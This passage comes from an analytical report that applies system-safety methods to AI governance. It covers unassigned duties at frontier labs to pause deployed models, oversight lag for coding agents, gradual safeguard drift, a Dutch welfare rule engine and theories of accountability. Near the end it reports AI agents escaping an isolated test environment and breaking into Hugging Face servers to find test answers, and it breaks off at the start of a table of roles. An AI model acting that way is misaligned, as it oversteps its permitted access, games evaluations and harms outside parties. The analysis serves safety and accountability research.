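| Decide how far to scale or deploy models | Executive safety officer | None |
| Allow temporary internal use before a full audit | Executive safety officer | None |
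| Maintain the policy on what the model may access | None | None |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and write quarterly summaries | None | None |
| Pause, restrict or reroute a model in use | None | None |
| Report safety incidents to the regulator | None | The incident itself |

The last four rows have no named executor. Two of them, the risk assessments with their quarterly summaries and the incident reports, are legal duties under California's SB 53, so an outsider might reasonably expect to find out who performs them. The access policy also needs someone to carry it out, because a model's access to internal systems can grow while it is in use and somebody has to decide when that access has become too broad.

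Companies also describe several mechanisms that limit what an agent can reach and do, but Carlucci and colleagues could not find out who writes the rules those mechanisms apply. A mechanism that works perfectly can still enforce a rule that is too loose. Code reviewers would probably not notice, because they examine one change at a time and have no reason to check the combined effect of a year of small changes.

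They also found that the documents name someone who can expand the use of an AI model, by allowing temporary internal use before an audit is complete, but no one who can cut it back. This is slightly overstated, since another row of their own model lets the same safety officer "authorise or restrict" deployment. The two rows are consistent if the officer can restrict a deployment when deciding on it, but no document states who can cut it back once it has begun. That narrower gap still matters, because staff may learn something alarming about an AI model only after they start using it.

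The blanks in the feedback column deserve as much attention as the missing names. One of Dobbe's four conditions is that a controller must be able to observe the process it controls. A safety officer who can approve an early deployment but hears nothing about it afterwards has no way of knowing when to reconsider.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, names more people than the composite does. Under it, internal experts draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the report's assessment is adequate and whether any development or deployment plans that depend on it can go ahead. They also receive colleagues' criticisms of the report and any available outside comments, which provide some of the feedback missing from the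 table.

The officer also approves relevant development and deployment decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, oversees resources and receives reports of possible violations. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one board member must receive it. If the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must approve the report too.

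The policy does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. The safer interpretation is that both must approve a plan, so either can block it. If the chief executive can overrule the officer, the officer is closer to an adviser, like the responsible-AI analyst whose requirements a product manager may set aside.

The policy also does not name anyone who must halt a model already in use. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, states that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The current policy's commitments to delay are narrower and depend on what competitors are doing. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. Naming a responsible person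 matters more for pauses that depend on judgement than for those required by a fixed rule, because someone must have the job of making that judgement.

Anthropic revised the policy in July, after the study appeared in June, but did not assign any of the four missing actions. The revision changed the threshold for automated research, the circulation and dating of risk reports, the disclosure of redactions and the arrangements for outside reviewers. Anthropic still listed this version as current on 2 December. The company plans a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It could use that policy to name who may slow or stop work.

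OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides the decision differently. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI Leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The advisory group also assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and advises on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The group is therefore responsible for assessing severe risks, but the power to decide belongs to "Leadership", which could mean one executive or several, and a control structure needs to show which.

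More recently, OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider internal use of its Astra model. This gives the company a point at which it can hold a model back, which narrows the gap for models that have not yet spread through the company. OpenAI also promises to "slow or stop" systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but this is a promise by the company as a whole. Carlucci and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework as a source on governance, but they do not list any roles from it, although they do for the other two companies.

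Carlucci and colleagues do not cite the separate documents that Anthropic and OpenAI have for their legal duties, a weakness that affects half of the missing actions. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, which also covers how it responds to safety incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how its practices meet Californian and European requirements. An analyst would have to check both documents before concluding that nobody is assigned to write the quarterly summaries or report incidents, because these two gaps may exist only in the documents that the study used.

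### Whether a missing name means a missing role

The main objection to this exercise is that a company may have assigned a responsibility without saying so publicly. Carlucci and colleagues accept this and claim only that the public record lacks the assignment.

Recent events support the objection, since Anthropic and OpenAI can evidently restrict their own work whether or not their frameworks state who decides. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay will last six weeks and that Amodei could extend it if the company has not made enough progress on safety by January. *OpenAI Overhauls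 AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run in August while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of its framework.

But these were planned decisions about a release and a training run, so they provide little evidence about who could withdraw a model that thousands of employees were already using, or how quickly that person could be reached outside working hours.

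The effect of not naming who is responsible depends on who needs to know. Responsibility for control can be assigned privately as well as publicly, as long as the person assigned and their colleagues know about it. Private assignment weakens accountability to outsiders, however, because journalists and researchers cannot question an official whose existence they can only guess at. Regulators are less affected, since they can address the company and leave it to find the right person. Companies may have good reasons to keep some details of their safeguards private, but publishing a job title would give an attacker very little help.

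Someone with inside access could resolve most of the uncertainty. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could ask to see where the company assigns each of the four actions, then ask the people named whether they know about the duty and what information they receive. Anthropic also commissions an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it has followed its policy's main procedures. That review would help less, because a company can follow every procedure in a policy that never assigned the responsibility.

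Carlucci and colleagues also present their map as one defensible version among others. The study therefore seems most useful as a list of questions to put to each company. Another team would probably arrive at a count other than 50, but any competent team would very likely ask who can stop a model in use.

### Decisions that come too late

Making the right person responsible for stopping an AI system achieves little if the order to stop arrives after the harm. In their second analysis, Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a much simpler map with three controllers: the company's safety and security staff, the engineer who gives the agent its tasks, and the agent itself, which changes the company's code.

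One of the researchers' eight hazards is that the safeguards no longer match what the model can do. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that safeguards must always be strong enough for the model's actual abilities. A second constraint is that if the safeguards fall behind, the company must notice and either strengthen them or restrict the model. The unsafe control action the researchers examine most closely is the safety staff shutting the agent down only after it has produced something harmful.

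With help from a language model, they generated about 250 loss scenarios for all the unsafe control actions and then grouped these into roughly 30 general types. The types fall into four classes, according to where in the loop the problem lies. The study doesn't assign these causes to roles, but each class suggests where to look:

- The controller has accurate information but acts wrongly or late. Safety staff may have to wait for a committee, assume that another team is handling the problem, or expect to pay a personal price for stopping useful work. Whoever sets the procedures and incentives has a duty here, as well as the staff.
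- The information is wrong, late or missing. If a warning waits in a queue, the duty belongs to those who run the monitoring and those who decide how many people read the warnings.
- The controller gives the right order, but nobody carries it out properly. The order may have to pass through another team, and whoever designed that route should have tested it.
- The order takes effect but no longer prevents the harm. Other systems may already have picked up the faulty code, which points to whoever decided how quickly changes may spread.

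AI agents' speed makes this harder than it would be with human programmers. In the composite company, a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 actions in that time. Carlucci and colleagues therefore add a constraint that oversight must be faster than the agent for any action that matters to safety. Otherwise, the company must slow the agent down or hold back its output until the reviewers catch up.

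These constraints are demands on "the system", so they still need owners. Someone has to measure the delay, and someone has to be able to slow the agents when it grows, which will be unpopular with engineers waiting for their code. The power to slow the agents seems to be the same power to restrict a model in use that the published documents don't assign to anyone by name.

### Safeguards that weaken gradually

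A company's safeguards might weaken over months even if it fills every role and acts promptly, and nobody does anything unreasonable. Erik Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) deals with this kind of change. The analyst lists the activities, called functions, that make up the work and describes each by up to six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. Two functions are connected when the output of one supplies an aspect of the other, as when one team's policy controls how another team reviews code.

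All work varies a little from day to day. The analyst asks what happens if several functions are carried out less strictly than usual at the same time, though each is still within its normal range. Hollnagel calls the combined effect resonance, and it can produce a bad outcome even though no single function has failed.

Carlucci and colleagues described the use of a coding agent as six functions. Four are daily activities: giving the agent work, writing the code, checking and integrating it, and monitoring the agent. The other two provide the computing infrastructure and set the policies. The policy function was especially important because it shapes all four daily activities, so looser policies weaken every check at once.

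This might happen through a series of sensible decisions. Under pressure to save time, staff might grant exceptions so that colleagues can finish urgent work, remove alerts that have never found a real problem, and leave the review rules unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision slightly reduces the company's margin of safety.

Nobody might notice if several checks gradually get worse. Suppose that three checks each miss 10% of problems and that their errors are independent, so one problem in 1,000 gets past all three. If each check gradually comes to miss 20%, eight in 1,000 get through, which is eight times as many. Each team sees only its own misses double, and it might attribute that to a busy quarter.

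The study describes three other patterns. A new model can suddenly make the safeguards outdated, because staff adjusted them to its predecessor. Reviewers who read an agent's explanation before its code may confirm the explanation instead of judging the code. As agents write more of the codebase, including its tests, their habits become part of the standard for judging later work.

FRAM describes activities and has no controllers, so it doesn't identify who should prevent the drift. That person should probably be the owner of the access and enforcement policies, a role the earlier STECA analysis showed to be missing. The owner would need information about the total effect of many small decisions, such as the number and age of exceptions, the amount of code per reviewer and the time between an alert and a response. They would also need the authority to withdraw an exception that another team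 relied on.

Carlucci and colleagues recommend that regulators consider requiring companies to disclose measures like these periodically. The public would see summaries, and an auditor would see the full figures in confidence, since some of them could help an attacker. This would supplement SB 53 and the EU code, because a company can describe its arrangements accurately in January and have much weaker ones by June without changing the description.

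The evidence for drift is weaker than the evidence for missing names. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how people are supposed to work. They show how drift could happen but do not claim that it has. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, mentions one possible real case, a gap in a safeguard that Anthropic failed to notice for eleven months. However, a lapse can last that long without being caused by drift.

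### Using the findings in evaluations and safety cases

Companies could use these findings in their existing procedures. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) points out that companies' frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of identifying risks, but do not describe a systematic method. Mylius suggests using STPA to check what the existing procedures cover.

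One of these procedures is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. If a loss scenario depends on an ability that has no threshold, the company may need to add one. If a scenario depends on a monitor missing a certain kind of error, the company can design an evaluation to measure how often that happens. If the problem is a late decision to stop, the company can run a drill and measure how long the decision takes.

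The results could also support a safety case like those that developers build with AMLAS. A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "staff can use the coding agent safely", and divides it into smaller claims that need evidence. STPA supplies many of the smaller claims, since the company should be able to show that it has prevented each loss scenario or made it unlikely. For the late shutdown, the claim might be that safety staff can stop any agent within ten minutes at any hour. The evidence would include drill results and a duty roster. If nobody has the authority to order a shutdown, the company cannot support the claim.

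Mylius argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly confident that a safety case covers every significant risk. This seems right, though STPA can't provide complete confidence. Mylius adds that even a company that deploys a model without a strong safety case would benefit from the analysis, because it would understand the remaining risks better.

A systematic method also lets language models do more of the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues used models this way and checked the results themselves. They caution that the models may have influenced which scenarios they considered, and they describe their scenarios as candidates, not a complete list.

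A company would then have to decide which of these candidates to address first. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately did not rank them, because a sound ranking needs records of past incidents, alerts and reviewers' workloads that only the companies have. Some of the remedies are easy enough that a ranking hardly matters. For example, to assign responsibility for stopping a model in use, a company needs to choose a person and a deputy, tell staff who they are, and make sure the alerts reach them.

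## Dividing responsibility between a public body, its supplier and outside watchdogs

A company can give any of its staff the duty to stop a model, but a city that buys software has much less power over the firm that wrote it, and almost none over the campaign groups that take up residents' complaints. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, August 2026) presents a hazard analysis that spans these separate organisations. It examines Avola, a program that caseworkers in a Dutch city use when deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits.

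Avola is a rule engine: it applies conditions that people wrote from the welfare laws and does not learn from data. An independent contractor, Bizzomate, developed it, and legal experts check that its rules match the law. Caseworkers see its recommendation and make the decision themselves. Faults in such a program should be easier to trace than those in a neural network, so most of the difficulty lies in the organisations around it.

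### Algorithm registers

The outsiders in the study started from the city's algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms that a government body uses. The Netherlands also launched a national register in early 2022. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows that it contained 1,421 descriptions in April 2026 and that 513 organisations had joined by June. Parliament has asked the government to explore whether registration should become a legal duty, according to the Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025).

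Entries in AI registers usually describe the software better than the people who use it. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all 409 entries in the Canadian government's first register. The entries have fields for the developer, the vendor and the data sources, but they tend to leave out how much discretion staff have, what training they receive and how they deal with uncertain results. An analyst drawing a control structure from these entries could name the supplier but not tell whether the human controllers were able to do their job.

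Registers may still do some good inside the organisations that fill them in. Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, concludes that they are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" that may have a disciplining effect on public bodies, though they are not yet a meaningful tool for transparency. A Dutch official quoted by NL Digital Government calls registration just the starting point for discussing safeguards, risks and responsibilities.

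The unnamed city in the Avola study lists 18 systems in use and two retired ones. The entry for Avola gives the datasets, the relevant laws and the ways to complain, and stresses that a caseworker makes the final decision. It also records that the city has assessed Avola's effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but gives no detail beyond "Yes" for either assessment.

### Six maps merged into one

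Eight people took part in the study. Three worked on algorithm governance for the municipality, and a fourth was Avola's product owner, who commissions the software and manages its development and maintenance. Two worked for the municipal ombudsman, an independent office that mediates between residents and the municipality. The other two came from civil society organisations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation. Nobody from Bizzomate took part, because the researchers were mainly interested in the register. Nobody who had applied for benefits took part either.

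Six of the eight drew maps; the product owner and one of the governance staff only gave interviews. The researchers held two three-hour workshops, one for the municipal staff and one for the outsiders. They handed out a draft map, based mainly on the register, with a worksheet of 11 questions, such as what was missing. Participants spent 40 minutes working individually to correct the map and another 40 comparing their maps. The researchers merged the six maps into one and carried out the STPA themselves.

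People's additions depended heavily on their jobs. Municipal staff added the politicians, above all the aldermen, who commissioned both Avola and the register and rely on the risk assessments when approving or rejecting a system. Civil society staff added routes for complaints, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also asked who had carried out the assessments, whether these still applied to the current version of Avola, and what body Bizzomate answered to. The ombudsman's staff added the least, mostly counsellors and youth organisations that a resident might turn to for help.

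Probably none of the six would have drawn all this alone, which is a good argument for asking several kinds of people. But six maps are very few, and the missing supplier matters more here than in a study of just the register, because the map shows only the little that the municipality and its critics know about Bizzomate.

### Following one wrongful refusal

The researchers wrote four hypothetical loss scenarios that together follow a wrongful refusal from the caseworker to the courts. The study did not find that Avola had caused anyone to lose benefits.

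In the first, Avola uses out-of-date personal data and wrongly recommends a refusal. The caseworker controls the decision and is supposed to catch the error, but they get no warning that the data are old, and they may trust Avola because it seems only to apply the law. Disagreeing also takes more work, because a caseworker who departs from the recommendation may have to write a justification, which quality-assurance staff then check. Avola's recommendation is officially advice, like the sepsis alert that physicians could ignore, but this procedure makes it somewhat more like a command. If quality-assurance staff review only departures, nobody checks the caseworker who agrees with a wrong recommendation. Reviewing a sample of agreements as well would supply the missing feedback.

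In the second scenario, the resident complains, and the municipality sends the complaint to the responsible caseworker, who can correct that one decision. If the fault lies in a rule, somebody at the municipality, presumably the product owner, must request a change, and Bizzomate must make it. But according to the fundamental rights assessment, nobody tracks error rates, and the researchers think it possible that nobody pools the complaints to look for patterns either. Bizzomate does receive incident reports, though one of the civil society participants could not tell whether these described residents' cases or were only technical logs.

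Pooling complaints can reveal a faulty rule that individual caseworkers would miss. Suppose a rule wrongly refuses 30 people in a year, ten of them complain, and the complaints fall at random among 40 caseworkers. On average, about 31 caseworkers will see no complaint, eight will see one and one will see two. Almost all of those who see a complaint will reasonably conclude that it was an isolated mistake. Anyone who saw all ten together, sorted by the rule Avola had applied, would suspect the rule.

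In the third scenario, the resident is still dissatisfied and goes to the ombudsman. The ombudsman is supposed to investigate, and the municipality has to cooperate. To judge the complaint, the ombudsman's staff need to know how Avola's makers turned the law into rules. The assessment mentions "legal tests" before deployment but not what they covered or their results, so the ombudsman may be unable to give the resident a proper answer.

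The fourth scenario ends in the civil courts, where a campaign group or the ombudsman might bring a case against the municipality or the developer. They would need evidence, and the register's "Yes" provides little. The municipality let the researchers read the full fundamental rights assessment, and they found no sign of rights violations. But where the form asked how the municipality measured errors, the answer was that these were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Anyone who obtained the document through a freedom of information request would find the same answer. The researchers attribute this answer to a lack of expertise or resources, but note that Bizzomate may well have tested Avola thoroughly without the results reaching the form.

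The municipality could estimate the error rate without much difficulty. If legal specialists decided 300 randomly chosen cases again by hand and found no errors, it could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%. The product owner would then know whether to request a change, and the ombudsman and the courts would have a figure to examine. In one interview question, the researchers quoted the assessment's statement that there were no "proper tools" for evaluating, auditing and assuring the algorithm, and asked why the municipality had deployed it anyway. The map should also include whoever made that decision.

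### Buyer and supplier

A municipality controls its supplier mainly through the contract, much of which it has to write before the software exists. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) examines this stage using tender documents from UWV, the Dutch public employment service, for a system that would match jobseekers to vacancies.

The tender covered privacy and security in detail, but it set no minimum standard for match quality and no way of measuring it. It also included no procedure for jobseekers' complaints and didn't mention anti-discrimination law. Caseworkers could send the supplier feedback on the results, but it was unclear whether the software would show them why it had suggested a match. A supplier could therefore meet every requirement and still deliver a system that worked noticeably worse for some groups.

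The tender study concludes that those who write a tender are responsible for including what the supplier needs to know about the setting. This seems right, since the buyer knows its own caseworkers and clients far better than the supplier does. UWV may have a complaints department that the tender left out, but that department's staff would then have to answer complaints about software that nobody had trained them to understand. The supplier also bears some responsibility, because a firm that builds recommendation software can be expected to know that such software may discriminate, and could ask why the tender does not mention this.

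The Avola study does not divide duties between the municipality and Bizzomate in detail. The following division is inferred from its scenarios.

| Safety constraint | Municipality's duty | Supplier's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Avola's rules must match the law | Have legal experts check each rule | Record which rules produced each recommendation |
| Errors must not go unnoticed | Decide a random sample of cases again and publish the error rate | Report faults found in its own tests |
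| A faulty rule must not stay in use | Pool complaints by rule and request the change | Correct the rule by an agreed date and list the past decisions it affected |
| An update must not introduce new errors | Approve each version before caseworkers use it | State what has changed and supply the test results |

The contract has to include each duty in the last column, because the municipality cannot otherwise insist on it. For example, if the supplier keeps no record of which rules it applied, the municipality cannot sort complaints by rule. The municipality should keep the duty to reopen past decisions, because only it can pay the benefits and residents have no contract with Bizzomate.

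Many municipalities may not have got this far. Jonk and Iren (2021), in *Governance and Communication of Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied eight Dutch municipal organisations and found that outside firms often helped develop their algorithms without any systematic governance. Practice may have improved in the five years since.

### What public professionals say about responsibility

For *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 professionals from ten Dutch public organisations. Half worked as data scientists or managers for bodies that used machine learning, and half worked for agencies that supervised its use. The researchers asked them broadly about risks and ways to reduce them, then sorted the answers using concepts from system safety.

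The risk factors fall into five groups: complicated organisations, weak safety culture, lack of knowledge, poor data and algorithms, and the complexity of the systems themselves. In STPA, these are causes rather than hazards.

Interviewees said that sharing the design with a private firm made it harder to know who was accountable when something went wrong, and that these firms understood the public body's work less well. Outside consultants took their knowledge with them when they left. One interviewee warned that people who share a responsibility tend to assume that "it will probably be all right". Another said that whoever is responsible should have the chance to prevent the accident, much like the principle that a duty needs matching authority.

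Problems also arose when data passed between public bodies. One citizen kept receiving wrong decisions because the organisation receiving the data understood them differently from the one that had issued them, which became clear only when all the organisations involved met. Something similar happened in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe) describes a box marked "1x1" on certain files, which meant that a person's case needed further assessment. Staff at the national debt collection centre, who had been told otherwise, took it to mean proven fraud and refused those people a personal payment plan. A public body that sends such a signal to another should have a duty to explain it and to check from time to time that the recipients still understand it.

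Delfos and colleagues also noted that few interviewees seemed to think in terms of explicit safety constraints or control structures, or to consider how safeguards tend to weaken over time. The researchers advise public bodies to look for gaps in their existing control structures and to treat safety as a task for the whole organisation rather than for its data scientists alone. They also want organisations to work out what knowledge each role needs before blaming staff for lacking it.

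The advice is sensible, but the interviews support it only indirectly. The researchers chose system safety first and then sorted the answers by its concepts, so the fit is unsurprising. They acknowledge that another theory might have fitted as well. None of the 12 interviewees reported that using a control structure had helped.

### Who decides which losses count

An STPA starts from a list of losses, which somebody has to write. In the Avola study, the researchers asked participants to help with the map but not with this list. The published extract of the analysis has three losses: denial of benefits, deterioration of the system's performance, and inability to contest a decision. Deteriorating performance looks more like a hazard than a loss, since it matters here for the wrong decisions it leads to.

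The extract does not list benefits paid to people who are not entitled to them as a loss, though an alderman with a tight budget might have put that first. Adding this loss would change what counts as unsafe. A caseworker who overrules Avola to grant a benefit could be causing a hazard, and checking only departures from its recommendations would look like a reasonable precaution. Whoever designed the existing procedure may well have had that loss in mind. Both losses are real, and hazard analysis cannot determine how much of one to accept to avoid the other.

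Setting the system's boundary involves the same kind of choice. The UWV tender put privacy inside the boundary but not discrimination. The tender study argues that such choices reflect the priorities of whoever has the power to draw the boundary, and that they may not notice they are using that power. Dobbe similarly criticises the International AI Safety Report for listing many risks without discussing how they were chosen or which others might have been missed.

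In a city, it would make sense for the elected council to approve the list of losses, because councillors answer to residents for this sort of trade-off. The analysts could attach a note of who proposed each loss, which proposals they rejected and why. A campaign group could then challenge the choice of losses, although the note would not make that choice neutral.

### The ombudsman's objection

The two members of the ombudsman's staff had a more basic doubt. They were more interested in how a decision affected a person than in how the system had produced it. One said their work was about "the human interest" and called the systems view "a completely different way of thinking". The other pointed out that the link between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map.

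De Troya and colleagues largely concede this, accepting that system maps cannot convey the human story and are unlikely to resonate with the people affected. They defend mapping because it revealed hazards that the register alone would not have shown, and because it led participants to ask questions that made the researchers re-examine their own assumptions. Mapping can also help watchdogs argue for fuller disclosure. These are good reasons for a watchdog to use a map, but the map still leaves out the citizen.

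Asking the ombudsman's staff at the first step might have helped more. They hear what happens to people while a complaint is under way, and could have proposed a loss such as "a resident cannot pay the rent while waiting for a review". The matching constraint is that nobody should go without essential money during a review, and somebody at the municipality would then need the duty and the budget to make emergency payments. On the existing list, a refusal that the municipality reverses after three months looks much like one reversed after three days. Some of what the ombudsman's staff meant would still be missing, since an office can meet every constraint while treating a resident coldly.

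### Influence without authority

Interviewees told Delfos and colleagues that citizens could help control the government's use of machine learning if they knew about it. The researchers call this unrealistic at present, because citizens meet none of the conditions for effective control very well. They have little insight into the risks, do not understand the systems and have few means of acting on them. Publishing a register entry therefore does not transfer any responsibility to citizens.

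Official watchdogs may also lack authority. The Dutch parliament made the data protection authority the country's "algorithm watchdog" but, as of 2024, had not extended the authority's legal mandate beyond privacy law. The municipal ombudsman can require the municipality to cooperate with an investigation, so the ombudsman can be responsible for investigating thoroughly and reporting its findings, but not for keeping Avola's rules correct, because it does not control them.

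A campaign group has even less power. It can request only the documents that any member of the public can, and it can change Avola only by persuading someone else, such as a councillor, a judge or the ombudsman. The STPA nevertheless lists "CSOs unable to contest Avola on technical grounds" as an unsafe control action, CSOs being civil society organisations. This is a mistake if the aim is to assign responsibility, because inverting the statement would produce a requirement that campaign groups contest Avola, which nobody can impose on them. The missing control action is the municipality's. Restating the entry as "the municipality does not publish error rates when it puts a new version into use" would give the duty to an organisation that can perform it.

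A campaign group can still be responsible for its own actions. It should check the cases before saying that Avola is refusing people wrongly, and if it notices a pattern, it should tell someone with the power to act. It would answer for this mainly to its members and funders. But it chose the task and may drop it when a grant runs out, so a municipality should not count on it as a safeguard. The municipality can give its own staff a duty to respond to the group's reports. For example, if a group reports ten similar-looking refusals, the municipality could require the product owner to examine the rule behind them within two weeks and publish the result.

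## Investigating an incident without reducing it to one person's blame

A product owner who finds a faulty rule behind ten refusals can probably get it corrected within days. Finding out why nobody noticed it earlier takes longer, because several people are involved and each has a reason to blame someone else. Leveson designed CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) for this kind of question. It uses the same control structure as STPA, but the analyst starts from a loss that has already happened and asks why the existing controls did not prevent it.

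### How CAST works

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson demonstrates the method on Citichem, a fictional chemical plant from a training exercise for accident investigators. Rain probably leaks into a storage tank while part of the plant is shut down. After the restart, a chemical in the tank reacts violently with the water, and a toxic cloud drifts over a nearby park and housing development, killing more than 400 people.

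The analysts first identify the hazard, an uncontrolled release of toxic chemicals, and the safety constraints that should have prevented it. They then reconstruct the control structure as it was at the time, including each controller's responsibilities, control actions and feedback. They also list the incident's 26 events, but Leveson considers such a list superficial because it doesn't explain why the events happened.

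To explain an incident, analysts examine the equipment and then move up the control structure one level at a time. For each controller, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did, why that seemed reasonable at the time, and what information it lacked. Leveson tells analysts to assume that most people mean well. If someone turns out to be incompetent, they then ask why the company hired that person and kept them in the job.

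At Citichem, a maintenance worker had to make sure the tank was dry. He found a little water, reported it, and was told to get the tank "bone dry". Either he left some water behind or more leaked in later. He was tired, working a 14-hour day, and believed the water was condensation. Nobody checked the tank after him. His manager accepted the same explanation and did not look for a leak. The manager had too few staff, very little time before the restart, and no way to report the water to anyone whose job was to investigate it.

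According to Leveson, whenever a constraint was violated, either nobody was responsible for enforcing it or somebody was but did not exercise adequate control. Both seem to have occurred here. The worker was responsible for drying the tank, but apparently nobody was clearly responsible for finding out how water had got in. Disciplining the worker would leave that second problem in place for the next restart.

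The analysts then look at how the controllers coordinated and whether the controls had weakened over time. Finally, they recommend changes to the structure. For Citichem, these include an independent check of safety-critical work, enough rest for the people doing it, and an investigation of any unexplained hazard before the plant restarts.

### Starting from an earlier hazard analysis

An organisation that has already carried out an STPA has mapped most of what it needs to investigate an incident. STPA works forward from constraints to responsibilities, and CAST traces the same links backward. If the sepsis alert contributed to a late diagnosis, for example, the hospital could begin with the maps from its STPA.

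Investigators can also use the hazard analysis done before the incident to locate the fault. Leveson asks whether Citichem had identified rainwater as a danger in its hazard analysis. If not, the company needs to improve how it analyses hazards. If so, someone failed to turn the finding into a working protection. A hospital could ask the same about an alert that does not go off for infants on a certain kind of breathing support. If the analysts had recorded that scenario but nobody had told the physicians, the investigation would move from the analysts to whoever was responsible for training the physicians.

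Investigators still have to check the old map against what people did. The sepsis map, for instance, showed two data teams that were really the same people.

### Learning and judgement

*Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, states that "Blame is for the courts." Leveson gives several reasons for calling blame "the enemy of safety". Investigators looking for a culprit tend to stop when they find one, and people who expect punishment say less. Arguments over whose mistake mattered most take time that investigators could spend finding the most effective remedy. Judgements about cause also depend on who makes them. Leveson cites research in which people high in an organisation tended to blame workers for accidents, while people lower down tended to blame the organisation.

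Theories of accountability start from a different problem, which is how to restrain people who have power over others. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, draws on Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, and others to define accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a manager, a regulator or an electorate. The forum must be able to ask the actor for information, discuss the answers, and impose a sanction. Kun insists that there is no accountability without a sanction. Kun's example is Magna Carta, which in 1215 allowed 25 elected barons to demand redress from the king of England and to use force if he refused.

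In a recent version of Leveson's control-loop diagram, the controller has responsibility, its control actions represent its authority, and feedback provides at least part of its accountability. Feedback gives the forum, the body to which the controller answers, the information it needs, but does not cover the forum's power to judge or sanction.

The two positions overlap. Leveson objects to blame as the aim of an investigation but allows a role for courts. Bovens, as Kun quotes him, thinks accountability should also prevent future harm, because people who expect hard questions change their behaviour in advance. The remaining disagreement is largely empirical, about whether the prospect of a sanction makes people more careful or more secretive.

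Protection from punishment probably both encourages people to report incidents and makes the reports less representative. When researchers examined nine years of helicopter reports from NASA's confidential aviation reporting system, breaches of federal regulations were by far the largest category. They suggested that this might reflect reporters' wish for immunity as much as the true frequency of breaches.

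Kun mentions a narrower view, from the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, that would reduce the conflict. On this view, accountability includes sanctions only for refusing to answer or answering inadequately. An engineer could be sanctioned for deleting the logs, but not for a bad decision they explained honestly. This rule suits CAST because the method depends on candid answers. It would not satisfy someone harmed by a reckless decision, however honestly its maker explained it, so courts would still need to deal with such cases.

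### Many hands and the nearest person

Even a forum that can impose sanctions has to decide whom to question. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to identify anyone who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, but he still thought that individuals should answer for their own contributions. A control structure can help because it records what each person contributed, or was supposed to contribute.

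When nobody does this work, the blame can fall on the human closest to an automated system, even though that person had little control over what happened. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation, calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, and the blamed person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers in a similar way. A physician required to obey every sepsis alarm would be in this position if the hospital then blamed them for unnecessary treatment.

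With AI agents, blame can also fall on the machine. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that saying a model has "gone rogue" puts accountability in the wrong place. Unlike an employee, a model has no career or professional standing to lose. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, also object to explaining a failure as "autonomous behaviour", because this hides the human decisions about training, permissions and deployment. They warn that companies may create liability for poorly paid workers, such as junior operators on short contracts who quietly correct the system's mistakes.

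Both errors have the same practical effect. Whether a company dismisses an operator or retrains a model, it can leave everybody else's responsibilities unchanged.

### The Hugging Face breach, role by role

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

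OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier opportunities to notice the danger. The roles in the table below come from that report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The last column lists questions a CAST analyst would ask next.

| Date | Role | What it did or knew | Question for CAST |
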